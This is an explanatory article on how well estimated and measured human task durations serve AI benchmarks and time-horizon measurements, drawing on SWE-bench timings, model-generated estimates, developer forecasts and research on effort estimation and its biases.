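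Mock AIME's precise-looking question times depend on several assumptions. The AIME is an American mathematics exam that gives students 180 minutes for 15 questions of increasing difficulty. Kwa, who had taken it four times, assumed that students should spend five times as long on the longest question as on the shortest, with the other times evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For the times to add up to 180 minutes, the shortest question has to take about 4.8 minutes and the longest about 24.

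Kwa then allowed for wrong answers. For several benchmarks in this comparison, Kwa estimated the total time that people would spend if one after another tried the task until somebody succeeded. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, this equals the time for one attempt divided by the success rate. In OSWorld, where people succeed 72% of the time, every duration rises by 38%. For the last AIME question, Kwa assumed a success rate of 10%, so the 24 minutes become

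24 / 0.10 = 240 minutes.

That is an hour longer than the whole exam. It follows from the definition, but it mostly reflects the assumed success rate and the choice of a student who would get about ten of the 15 questions right. A stronger student would have a much shorter duration for the same question. METR's main suite doesn't use this correction, so its durations are not quite comparable with these.

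### Asking language models

Researchers can also ask a language model to estimate how long a task would take, which costs almost nothing and works for any task. The creator of WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, had no money to pay people to attempt them and asked four models for estimates instead: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. For each of the 17 tasks, each model estimated how long a median AI researcher would need to reach five scores, from 25% to 95%. This gave 85 estimates per model, or 340 in all.

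In one task, the researcher has a thousand sets of 512 points. Some of the points in each set trace out a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The researcher must train a program to recognise the shape. Random guessing would get 20% right, so 25% is only slightly better than chance, and reaching 95% takes a good method.

The prompt given to the models described the task, the computer and the researcher, who worked alone and could submit only five solutions for official scoring. It also included programs that AI models had written for the task, with their scores and output. The shapes task had nine such programs, which scored from 20.3% to 98.3%. Each model had to name the main difficulties first, then explain each estimate and give it in any unit. If a score seemed impossible, the model was supposed to give a very large amount of time and explain why. That instruction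 may have inflated some of the longest estimates, since no number of months is correct for something a researcher cannot do.

The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and Claude Opus 4.5's were usually among the lowest. WeirdML's creator also estimated the times for three tasks before looking at the models' answers. These estimates were about a third of the models' for a score of 25%, and about an eighth for a score of 95%.

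The creator believes the models overestimate the time needed for high scores. A person with weeks to spend can find shortcuts, such as working out how the data was generated and producing more of it, or labelling examples by hand. The models may not have given these shortcuts enough weight, although the prompt explicitly allowed labelling by hand. But the creator designed the tasks and knows where the tricks are, so the creator's lower estimates could easily be too low for a median researcher who has never seen the tasks.

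To calculate time horizons, the creator entered each attempt by an AI agent in the data four times, once with each model's estimated duration. The 50% time horizon rises from about 24 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). When the creator adjusted all the durations to match the human estimates for the three tasks, the horizons fell by a factor of three to eight and the doubling time rose to 5.7 months. The doubling time rose because the adjustment shortens the hardest tasks most, and those matter more for the recent models.

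A doubling time of about five months is similar to what METR has found with mostly measured durations. The adjustment also brings the horizons closer to METR's. Dividing 38 hours by three to eight gives roughly 5 to 13 hours, and METR's estimate for the same model was about 12 hours, according to Cotra. The WeirdML creator thinks this match is probably a coincidence, which seems right because the adjustment depends on one person's guesses about three tasks.

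Another check favours the models' original estimates. If the durations were a good guide to difficulty for AI, an agent's horizon should be about the same whether it is based only on low scores or only on high ones. GPT-5's horizon was shorter for the high scores, and the gap widened after the adjustment. The creator is unsure what to make of this.

One possible explanation is that the models were partly estimating how hard the tasks are for AI. The prompt showed them the scores AI-written programs had achieved, with gaps at scores no AI had reached. A model that sees no example above 80% could conclude that 90% is hard and estimate a long time for it. The estimates would then agree with the agents' results even if they were wrong about how long people take. Using four models doesn't remove this problem, because all four saw the same examples. Running the prompt again without the programs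 would show how much they affect the estimates. Testing whether the hours are right would require timing researchers on the tasks, which nobody has done.

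## How close are the estimates when someone is timed?

A few studies have both an estimate and a recorded time for the same software task. When the two differ, the estimator may have misjudged the work, or the estimate may be accurate for someone who knows the code well, while the person timed was new to it.

### Contractors on six SWE-bench issues

To check the time bins in SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues had contractors make seven timed attempts at six of its issues. They drew four of the issues at random from the bin for repairs of under 15 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one of the four repairs fitted the bin. The geometric mean is

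(8 × 26 × 67 × 84)^(1/4) ≈ 32.9 minutes,

or 8.4 times the 3.9 minutes that METR uses for issues in this bin. The other two issues came from the bin for one to four hours. Both took between two and three hours, and the average was 131.6 minutes, only 10% more than the 120 minutes METR uses there. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the annotators underestimated contractors' times most on the easiest issues.

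Part of the factor of 8.4 comes from METR's choice of 3.9 minutes to represent a bin that runs up to 15. If METR had used 15 minutes, the contractors would still have taken 2.2 times as long as estimated, on average. So the annotators' labels were too low for contractors whichever value in the bin is used, but the choice of 3.9 could account for most of the discrepancy.

Four issues are too few to show how large the underestimate is. If the times in this bin are log-normal, the 95% confidence interval for their geometric mean runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours. The direction is much clearer. Suppose a contractor could really do four in five of the bin's issues in under 15 minutes. The chance that at least three of four random issues would take longer is then

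4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.027,

or less than 3%.

Differences in speed between contractors don't explain the gap either. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data implies that a person's time on a task typically differs from the task's average by a factor of about 2.3. Averaging over four people reduces this to a factor of about 1.5, far below the gap of 8.4.

The two longer issues are weaker evidence. They suggest the annotators' estimates were about right for repairs of a few hours, but another two issues could easily have given a different answer. METR timed nobody on issues in the 15-minute-to-1-hour bin or the longest bin, so more than half of the benchmark has no timed check.

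The estimates may have been so much worse for short repairs because a newcomer needs time to prepare for any repair, such as by reading the instructions and finding the right part of the code. If this takes 20 minutes, a 4-minute repair takes six times as long, and a two-hour repair only 17% longer. The timings roughly fit this explanation. Contractors took about 29 minutes longer than METR's figure on the short issues and 12 minutes longer on the long ones. The annotators would have left out most of this preparation time, since they were estimating for an engineer already familiar with the code.

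### Maintainers and contractors on the same repairs

METR's experiment with its own code repository shows how much context can affect how long a job takes. Both of the times it compares were recorded, so the difference doesn't come from misjudged estimates. Kwa and colleagues collected five recent issues and split one into two because it described two unrelated pieces of work. They recorded how long the maintainers took on all six resulting jobs and report contractors' times for four. Maintainers then scored the solutions as they would any proposed change to the code, from 0 (needs fundamental rework) to 1 (can be merged as it is).

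| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stops with an error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Reweight runs in a resampling procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add comments to ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |
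| The other half of the divided issue | 235 min | – | – | – | – |
| A further issue | 20 min | – | – | – | – |

The plotting repair, for which both solutions got full marks, is the clearest case. An advance estimate of 5 minutes would have been exactly right for a maintainer and far too low for a contractor, even if the estimator had understood the work correctly.

The resampling job is harder to interpret. Its one-sentence description stated that the procedure did not currently reweight runs. A maintainer would know which weights were meant and where they belonged, but a contractor had to work this out from the code. The contractor's solution scored only 0.25, so the attempt is censored and shows only that the contractor needed more than 113 minutes to finish the repair. The lower end of Kwa and colleagues' range of 5 to 18 times therefore comes from an unfinished repair. On the three jobs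 that contractors finished to a mergeable standard, the ratios run from 14 to 19.

The low score is probably fair, since maintainers graded consistently. Their scores for the same work correlated at 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors who tried grading. Contractors also took 2.3 times as long to grade each solution, at 8 minutes against 3.5 for maintainers. That ratio is much smaller than the ratios for the repairs, so the effect of context evidently depends on the kind of work.

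With these results, one can split the SWE-bench gap into the effect of context and the estimator's own error:

contractor's time / estimate = (contractor's time / familiar engineer's time) × (familiar engineer's time / estimate)

For the shortest bin, the left side is 8.4. If an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code needs 3.9 minutes for a typical repair, context explains the whole gap. If that engineer needs about 12 minutes, as the number of changed lines suggests, context contributes a factor of 2.7 and the error in the 3.9-minute figure contributes a factor of 3.1. The second split seems more plausible, but the timings can't show which is right, because nobody in METR's test had the experience with the code that the annotators assumed. A direct test would give contractors a few hours with the code before starting the clock.

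### Whether context adds minutes or multiplies them

On long tasks, it matters a great deal whether lack of context adds a fixed amount of time or multiplies the time needed. In the table, the ratio varies by more than a factor of three, but the extra time stays between 64 and 93 minutes, so the added time looks fixed. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques, and had questions such as "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking versions of data). They would have to learn these things however large or small the repair was.

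But the pattern is less convincing than it looks. Three of the four maintainers' times are 5 minutes, so the extra times on those three would also have been similar if extra time were proportional to the length of the job. Only the resampling job is longer, and the contractor didn't finish it.

The 235-minute job could have shown whether a newcomer needs a fixed amount of extra time or a multiple of the insider's time, but there is no contractor's time for it. A contractor would have taken a little over five hours if newcomers need an extra 80 minutes, or about 63 hours if they take 16 times as long. An insider's estimate for a four-hour job is good enough in the first case and nearly useless in the second.

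A fixed 80 minutes for acquiring context is probably too little for work that involves a whole system. Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks at a company before it benefits from their work. The time needed to acquire context presumably depends on how much of the system a task involves. A month-long task may involve most of it, although some long tasks stay within one small component.

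METR designed the tasks in its main suite to need little context, so the gap between insiders and contractors should be smaller there than in its own repository, though it probably doesn't disappear. METR warns on its page of current figures that its durations likely overestimate how long professionals would take for equivalent work in their own jobs. In the 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding on a network, and someone who had used the technique that week would not need to do this.

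Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured durations shorter than an average engineer's. An estimator who pictures an average engineer could therefore give too high a figure, even after allowing for the time a newcomer needs to learn the code.

### Developers who forecast their own work

The problem of context mostly disappears when people estimate jobs that they then do themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 issues. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools.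 A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue.

The 110 issues that developers did without AI are the relevant ones for comparison with ordinary task durations. For these, the correlation between forecast and recorded time was 0.59. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the plotted points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 that there is no linear relation.) Squaring 0.59 gives about 0.35, so the forecasts account for roughly a third of the variation in recorded times. For issues done with AI, the corresponding correlation was 0.64.

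One issue the paper presents in detail is a bug in a function that splits text into sentences. Given a phrase such as "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function returned the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer forecast one hour without AI and needed 24 minutes, with no further work after review. The forecast was 2.5 times the actual time, even though the developer knew the project well and the bug was clearly described. This single example doesn't show that developers overestimated in general.

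The correlations also don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall. If every job had taken exactly twice as long as its forecast, the correlation would still have been 1. Becker and colleagues call the developers broadly well calibrated on the relative time issues take, which is a little generous for a correlation of 0.59. The forecasts helped tell longer jobs from shorter ones, but they left most of the variation in actual times unexplained.

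Indirect evidence suggests that some of the forecasts were too low. Becker and colleagues asked developers for issues of at most two hours and told them to break up anything longer. The issues done without AI still averaged about 1.7 hours, a figure derived from the overall average of 2.0 hours and the difference between the two groups. Since some issues took well under an hour, others must have taken considerably more than two. The developers either underestimated those or didn't keep strictly to the limit. Recorded times also include changes made after another developer's review, which are easy to forget in a forecast.

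The two-hour limit probably lowers the correlation as well, because it is harder to predict whether a job will take 40 minutes or 70 than whether it will take an hour or a month. The same developers, making errors of the same relative size, would get a much higher correlation on tasks ranging from a minute to several weeks. Estimates could therefore correlate highly with actual times across a whole benchmark and still be far off on individual tasks.

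The recorded times have some weaknesses too. Developers reported their own hours and sometimes worked on several issues at once. Most made screen recordings, and Becker and colleagues labelled 128 of these in detail. They discarded recordings that were broken, showed cheating, or differed in length from the reported time by more than 20%, leaving 74. Some self-reported times were therefore noticeably off, but it's unclear how many, because the 54 discarded recordings aren't broken down by reason.

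A forecast can also influence how long the task takes. The developers chose the issues and worked on each until they were satisfied with it. Someone who had forecast an hour might stop improving the code after about an hour, or keep polishing it until then. This would make the forecasts look more accurate than they would be for a task with a fixed standard. The projects' strict reviews limited how far developers could cut corners, but didn't stop them from doing more than necessary. Unlike METR's baseliners, the developers had no financial reason to hurry, since they were paid $150 an hour.

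The trial is better known for its finding about AI. Developers expected early-2025 AI tools to shorten their work by 24%, but the tools lengthened it by 19%. Their mistake about the tools' effect is not evidence that they misjudge how long their work takes without AI. The relevant result for that question is the correlation of 0.59.

### Estimates and tracked time on 1,000 tickets

A much larger comparison comes from a November 2025 Anthropic study of how much time people save by using its model Claude. The study relied on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI, so Anthropic tested such estimates on software work with known times. It used tickets from open-source projects in Jira, a program teams use to list and track their work. The tickets included both the developers' initial estimates and the time they later recorded. The table gives the results for 1,000 of them.

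| Estimator | Information available | Rank correlation | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The ticket, the codebase and experience of similar tasks | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The ticket's title and description | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples | The same, plus ten other tasks with their recorded times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation depends only on whether the estimates put the tickets in the right order. The correlation of logarithms also depends on the ratios between durations, so a step from one hour to two counts the same as a step from ten to twenty. It is more relevant to time horizons, which also use the logarithm of the duration.

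Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' own. That is true of how well they rank the jobs by length, where the correlation with recorded times is 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. The difference is large on the logarithms of the times, where the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation (0.67²) and Claude's for 21% (0.46²). The comparison is unfair to Claude, which had only a short description of each job, but researchers who ask a model to estimate an untimed task may not have much more than that to give it.

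These correlations leave room for large errors. Suppose the recorded times typically differ from their average by a factor of four. (This number is invented for illustration.) Once one corrects the developers' estimates for any overall bias, the typical remaining error is

4^√(1 − 0.67²) ≈ 2.8,

so a ticket with an estimate of four hours could easily take an hour and a half or eleven hours. For Claude the corresponding factor is 3.4. Without any estimate, guessing the average every time would give an error of a factor of four, so even the developers' estimates remove only part of the uncertainty about a single ticket.

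Anthropic also found that Claude's estimates were much more compressed than the developers'. Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones, with a greater tendency to overestimate overall. For example, if tasks range from 15 minutes to 8 hours and an estimator gets the middle right but halves the range on a logarithmic scale, the 15-minute task would be estimated at about 36 minutes and the 8-hour task at about 3.4 hours.

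Estimators with little information can be expected to compress the range of durations. If they can't tell from a title and a few sentences whether a task is unusually long, a guess near the average is usually the safest. Such guesses are reasonable for individual tasks but form a poor scale for measuring AI agents, because the longest tasks all look shorter than they are.

The SWE-bench annotators' errors went the other way, with estimates more spread out than the recorded times. METR's figures for the two bins with timed issues differ by a factor of 31 (120 minutes against 3.9), but the contractors' times differed by a factor of only 4. Context and METR's choice of 3.9 minutes probably explain much of this, but no single correction would suit both sets of estimates. Multiplying short estimates by eight would improve METR's figures for SWE-bench and make Claude's worse.

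WeirdML's creator suspects that models make the opposite error on the hardest tasks. Both could be right, because a Jira ticket contains few clues that a job is hard, while the WeirdML prompt contained many.

The recorded times on the tickets are less reliable than a supervised baseline. Developers can see the original estimate when they enter their hours, and someone who can't remember whether a job took three hours or five may well enter the four that the ticket predicts. That would raise the correlation between estimates and recorded times without making the estimates better. The tickets may also come from unusually careful teams, since many projects record neither estimates nor hours.

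### Agreement between estimates is a weaker test

Claude's estimates agree with each other much better than they agree with recorded times. Anthropic asked Claude about the same 1,800 conversations using differently worded prompts, such as "skilled professional" in one and "employee with appropriate skills" in another. The logarithms of the estimates had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between prompts, about twice the 0.46 between Claude's estimates and the tracked times on the tickets. The two tests used different tasks, but the size of the difference suggests that Claude's estimates can be very consistent and still often wrong.

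The same caution applies to a check in which METR (2026) compared a language model's estimates with 34 from its own staff. The tasks came from coding agent transcripts and included new features, refactoring and bug fixes. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and another estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and issues. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83.

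METR notes that its correlation of 0.83 is higher than the 0.67 that Anthropic reported for developers. But Anthropic's figure compares developers' estimates with tracked time, while METR's compares a model's estimates with those of its staff. The same cues, such as the amount of code produced, may have misled both the staff and the model. METR also cautions that its sample of 34 is small. The check shows that a model can roughly reproduce the staff's guesses, which saves them time, but it doesn't show how long the work would have taken.

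### Almost none of the timed work lasts a day

Most of the work in these comparisons took between a few minutes and a few hours. The longest SWE-bench repairs that METR timed took less than three hours. In METR's own repository, the longest job took a maintainer just under four hours, and there is no contractor time for it. The issues in the developer trial took about two hours on average, and the trial excluded any that the developers expected to take much longer.

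Anthropic's tickets are the only set likely to include many jobs of more than a day. But the correlations combine all 1,000 tickets, so they don't show how accurate the developers were on the longest ones. Anthropic reports that Claude underestimated long tickets, which is a reason to distrust a model's estimates for long tasks in particular.

METR's suites contain long tasks, but the published durations don't include researchers' estimates for the tasks that people finished, so estimated and measured times can't be compared. Even if the researchers could estimate those tasks well, they could be less accurate on the tasks that need estimates, which are often harder and include most of the long ones.

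## What does research on effort estimation say about the errors?

Almost none of the comparisons on AI benchmark tasks cover work longer than a day, but psychologists and software engineers have checked estimates for much longer jobs. According to Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, expert judgement is the most common way of estimating how much work a software project will need. The findings need careful interpretation because many studies ask when people will finish a job, while a task's duration is the number of hours they work on it.

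### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student predicted when they would hand it in, and also when they would do so if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible.

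| Prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| If everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| If everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

The theses took 64% longer than the students' best guesses. The real gap was larger, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The predictions were still somewhat informative, as their correlation with the actual times was 0.77.

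In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about possible problems, and 1% were about past problems. Buehler and colleagues conclude that people imagine how the work will go and largely ignore how similar work went in the past. An annotator who reads a finished repair and imagines writing it may similarly overlook how past repairs went.

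But the 64% can't be used to correct estimates of working hours. In a further experiment, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Those given no special instructions predicted they would finish after 5.5 days on average, and they finished after 6.8. They misjudged when they would do the tutorial, but could still have correctly estimated how long the work would take.

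### Observers and the people doing the work

Most benchmark annotators estimate how long a job would take somebody else. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 observers each student's deadline and prediction, then asked them to predict when the same students would finish the tutorial. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too long, whereas the students' own predictions had been 1.3 days too short. Observers thought more than the students did about what could go wrong and, when they had the information, about how late the student usually finished assignments.

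The observers were mostly predicting how long students would put off an hour's work. Annotators aren't asked to predict that kind of delay, so the observers' overestimates don't show that annotators overestimate too.

The experiments in Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, are closer to what annotators do, because they asked only how long the work itself would take. In one of them, a coin flip decided which of two students would do a task and which would watch. The task was either to count 250 sheets of paper into stacks of ten or to circle the spelling errors in a one-page story. Half of the 106 pairs estimated the time beforehand, with these median results:

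| Task | Estimate by the person doing it | Estimate by the observer | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paper | 5 min | 4 min | 7 min |
| Finding spelling errors | 5.5 min | 6 min | 4 min |

Both the people doing the tasks and the observers underestimated the counting task and overestimated the spelling task, with no significant difference in bias. The people doing the tasks had some idea whether they would be faster or slower than others (a correlation of 0.38), while the observers had none. That advantage matters little for a benchmark, which needs the time a typical competent person would take.

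The best assumption is therefore that annotators make about the same errors as someone about to do the work, and that whether they estimate too high or too low depends on the task. Experience can add another error. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Hinds in which people remembered their first attempt at a phone or Lego task as shorter than it was, and also underestimated how long a novice would take. An employee who has done many of a benchmark's tasks could easily underestimate an outside contractor's time in the same way.

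### Overruns in software projects

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed studies of how well people predict working time in *From Origami to Software Development* (2012) and summarised the results in their book *Time Predictions* (2018). Estimates were typically off by 20–30% in either direction, and the review found no general tendency to guess too low. For software projects of at least 100 work hours, however, the median overrun was about 20%. With an overrun of that size, a benchmark task estimated at 100 hours would take 120, a far smaller error than the factor of 8.4 for contractors on the shortest SWE-bench issues.

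Errors in benchmark estimates are probably larger, partly because a benchmark task has a fixed standard of success, while people can adjust an ordinary project to fit its estimate. The developers who forecast their own issues may have done this. One company in the book paid project leaders a bonus for accurate estimates. Accuracy improved greatly the next year, but productivity fell because the leaders had raised their estimates and filled the extra time.

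Selection can favor underestimates in client projects and overestimates in benchmark tasks. A client who takes the cheapest of ten bids will tend to choose a company that underestimated the work, so overruns would be common even if the companies' errors averaged out to zero. Researchers have no reason to choose benchmark tasks for their low estimates. They are more likely to favor high estimates, since a researcher who wants long tasks may pick those with the highest estimates, and an unusually large share of those will be overestimates.

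### Short tasks and long tasks

Studies also commonly find that people overestimate how long short tasks take and underestimate long ones. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found this for tasks of between 1 and 15 minutes, with overestimation changing to underestimation at about two minutes. Software estimates show a similar pattern, with unbiased or overly high estimates for small tasks and overruns on large projects.

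Part of this pattern can come from how researchers sort the tasks. Suppose several equally experienced people do the same job, each with an estimate of 100 hours. Some are lucky and take 80 hours, and others are unlucky and take 130. If researchers sort the results by actual time, the "long" jobs will all appear underestimated and the "short" ones overestimated, although the job was the same. This is a form of regression to the mean, since an unusually long time is often partly due to bad luck that no estimate could have included.

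Sorting tasks by their estimates reverses the effect. If a job always takes 100 hours and different people guess between 70 and 140, the highest estimates are overestimates. Of the 13 studies Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared, all seven that sorted by actual time or cost found more underestimation for larger tasks, while those that sorted by estimate or budget found little or none.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by fixing the size of each task themselves. When people estimated how long it would take to count stacks of paper, they were more optimistic about the larger stacks. So the pattern is partly real, at least for tasks of a few minutes, but it isn't clear how much it contributes to overruns on large projects.

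An untimed benchmark task has only an estimated duration. If the estimate is 40 hours, the relevant studies are those that sorted by estimate, and they give little reason to think the task takes longer. It would therefore be a mistake to raise all the long estimates because large projects tend to overrun.

What counts as long also depends on the other tasks in the set. In one experiment, people watched a circle on a screen and then tried to reproduce how long it had been there. They underestimated an interval of 847 milliseconds when it was the longest in the set, and overestimated it a week later, when it was the shortest. Similarly, an annotator who has spent days on half-hour repairs may underestimate a ten-hour job.

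### Anchoring and the list of bins

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number the estimator has just seen, even if that number is irrelevant. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, groups of software professionals estimated the same task after hearing how long the customer expected it to take and being told to ignore that figure.

| Customer's expectation | Median estimate |
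|---|---|
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
| None given | 160 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

An expectation of four hours lowered the estimates more than one of 40 hours did, even though four hours was absurd for this task. The effect seemed somewhat weaker, but was still present, in an experiment where researchers paid software companies for their estimates.

A fixed list of bins gives every annotator the same anchors. The longest option for SWE-bench Verified was "over 4 hours", which suggests that four hours is a long time for one of these issues. An annotator who is unsure whether a repair takes three hours or six may choose the bin from one to four hours. If the list had included a day, a week and a month, the same annotator would probably have chosen a longer time. This is an inference from experiments that used single numbers as anchors, but researchers could easily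 test it by giving two groups of annotators different lists.

The unit people estimate in also affects their estimates. In an experiment with 74 software professionals, half estimated in work hours and half in workdays. The researchers converted the workdays to hours using each person's own count of hours per day. For the smaller of two tasks, the estimates averaged 45 hours when people answered in hours and 88 when they answered in days. For the larger task, the averages were 224 and 335 hours. Bins in minutes and hours may therefore lead to lower estimates than bins in days.

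Effort estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that software professionals gave much lower estimates when asked how much they could complete in a set number of hours than when asked how many hours the work would take. This would be a problem for anyone guessing, without timing people, how far a researcher would get on an open-ended task in eight hours.

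Estimates also influence each other. Software professionals' median estimate for a medium-sized task was 195 hours if they had just estimated a large task and 95 hours if they had just estimated a small one. A benchmark builder can reduce this error by giving each annotator the tasks in a different random order.

### Medians, means and sums

An estimator who understands the work perfectly still has to decide which number to give. People's times on a task have a long tail on the high side, because nobody can take less than zero hours but somebody can always take five times as long as usual. Suppose the times are log-normal, with a median of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 1 for their natural logarithms. Then

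most likely time = 10 × e^(−1) ≈ 3.7 hours

median = 10 hours

mean = 10 × e^(1/2) ≈ 16.5 hours.

Half of people finish the task in under 10 hours, but the mean time is 16.5 hours. An estimate of 10 hours is correct for METR's purposes because the geometric mean of log-normal times equals their median, but someone paying by the hour would need to budget for the mean.

Estimators rarely say which number they mean. When Jørgensen asked software developers about estimates they had just given, 37% said they had assumed no unexpected problems and 27% had given the most likely time. Only 5% had given the median, 9% had given a time they were very unlikely to exceed, and 22% didn't know. In the example above, a developer who correctly gives the most likely time would say 3.7 hours, little more than a third of the duration METR needs. A benchmark builder could avoid some of this confusion by asking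 for the time within which half of competent people would finish.

The gap between median and mean matters more when a researcher estimates a long task by adding up its parts. Suppose a task has ten parts, each with a median of 10 hours and the same spread as before. The medians add up to 100 hours, but the mean total is 165. If the parts vary independently, the median total is about 150 hours, and the chance of finishing within 100 is only about one in eight. At least one of the ten parts is likely to take far longer than its median, and the others can't easily offset the overrun because each can finish at most 10 hours under its own median.

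The parts of a real task don't vary independently, because a person who is slow on one part is likely to be slow on the others. If the parts varied together perfectly, the median total would be 100 hours. The typical total should therefore be between 100 and 150 hours.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a software project with 443 recorded tasks. The estimates were too high for 215 tasks and too low for 196, yet the project took 3,130 hours instead of the predicted 2,723, an overrun of 15%. Among 4,000 software projects in another study they cite, the median overrun was about zero and the mean was 107%.

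### Which remedies work

Records of similar work are a better basis for estimates than memory. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) concludes that people underestimate how long future tasks will take partly because they remember past ones as shorter than they were.

Even accurate memories don't help much if people fail to apply them. When Buehler and colleagues asked some of the students with the computer tutorial to recall when they usually finished assignments, their predictions were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when students also had to describe how they might finish the tutorial at their usual time. On average, those students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Individual predictions were still off by about two days, but they were now too late as often as too early.

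A benchmark builder can compare recorded estimates with the times people then took. Suppose two in ten past tasks took at most 90% of their estimate, and eight in ten took at most 150%. Assuming a log-normal distribution, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen calculate that a new task estimated at 10 hours has a median time of 11.6 hours and a 90% chance of taking between 7 and 19 hours. METR's researchers could collect such records by writing down an estimate before each timed attempt, which would take almost no extra work.

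Relying on a single past task is risky. One government organisation based its estimate for a new software project on a similar past project that had gone unusually well, and the new project overran badly. When the most similar past task is unusual, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest giving it half the weight and a broader average of similar work the other half.

Breaking work into parts tends to raise the estimate, so it helps mainly when people would otherwise guess too low. In one experiment with office tasks, joint estimates for several tasks were 13% and 26% too low in two groups, while the totals of separate estimates were 0% and 8% too low. In another experiment, joint estimates were 2% and 5% too high, and the totals of separate estimates were 9% and 10% too high. In a study of software tasks, separate estimates were higher but less accurate.

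The evidence for checklists is better. Projects that used one had estimates 10% too low on average, compared with 38% for projects that didn't, although the projects may have differed in other ways. A checklist for annotators could include setting up the software, finding the relevant code and waiting for slow tests.

Combining independent estimates reduces random errors but not shared ones. If three annotators are each typically off by a factor of two, in unrelated directions, the geometric mean of their estimates is typically off by a factor of

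2^(1/√3) ≈ 1.5.

But if all three forget that a newcomer has to learn the codebase, their average will be too low as well. The 123 observers of the computer tutorial also shared an error, and their average prediction of 8.5 days was still 1.7 days too late.

Feedback seems to help most when people estimate somebody else's work. Software professionals estimated how long 30 tasks had taken other developers, and learned the actual time after each estimate. For each task, they gave a range they were supposed to be 90% sure of. The ranges contained the actual time for 64% of the first ten tasks and 81% of the last ten. Developers who estimated their own work stayed strongly overconfident, and a programme in which people reflected on their past errors didn't make their estimates more accurate.

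Annotators usually estimate other people's work, so a benchmark builder could have them practise on timed tasks before they label the rest. This is feasible for repairs that take an hour or two, but there are hardly any recorded times for tasks that take several days.

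## Why are there so few timed baselines longer than a day?

Timed baselines longer than a day are scarce mainly because they are expensive. The cost per task grows faster than the task's length, because people fail long tasks more often and researchers have to pay for the failures too.

### The cost of a set of baselines

The cost of measuring durations for a set of tasks is roughly

cost = tasks × (successes wanted per task ÷ success rate) × hours per attempt × hourly pay.

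Suppose a researcher wants three successful attempts at each of 20 forty-hour tasks and pays $100 an hour. If half of the attempts succeed, three successes take six attempts on average, and the cost is

20 × (3 ÷ 0.5) × 40 × $100 = $480,000.

This assumes that people who fail still work the full 40 hours. If they stopped after ten hours on average, the cost would fall to $300,000, but the researcher would learn less from their attempts.

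A commenter on an online forum estimated that having people try 200 SWE-bench issues would cost about $20,000, also at $100 an hour. That is $100 per issue, compared with $24,000 per task in the example, where each attempt is 40 times as long and each task gets six attempts instead of one. The commenter mainly wanted to know how often people succeed. One attempt per issue is enough for that, but measuring a reliable duration for each issue would take more attempts.

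For tasks that take several weeks, even a single attempt is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, and the journalist Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one 160-hour baseline would therefore cost at least $8,000. If half of all attempts succeed, getting three successes would take six attempts and cost at least $48,000 for that one task.

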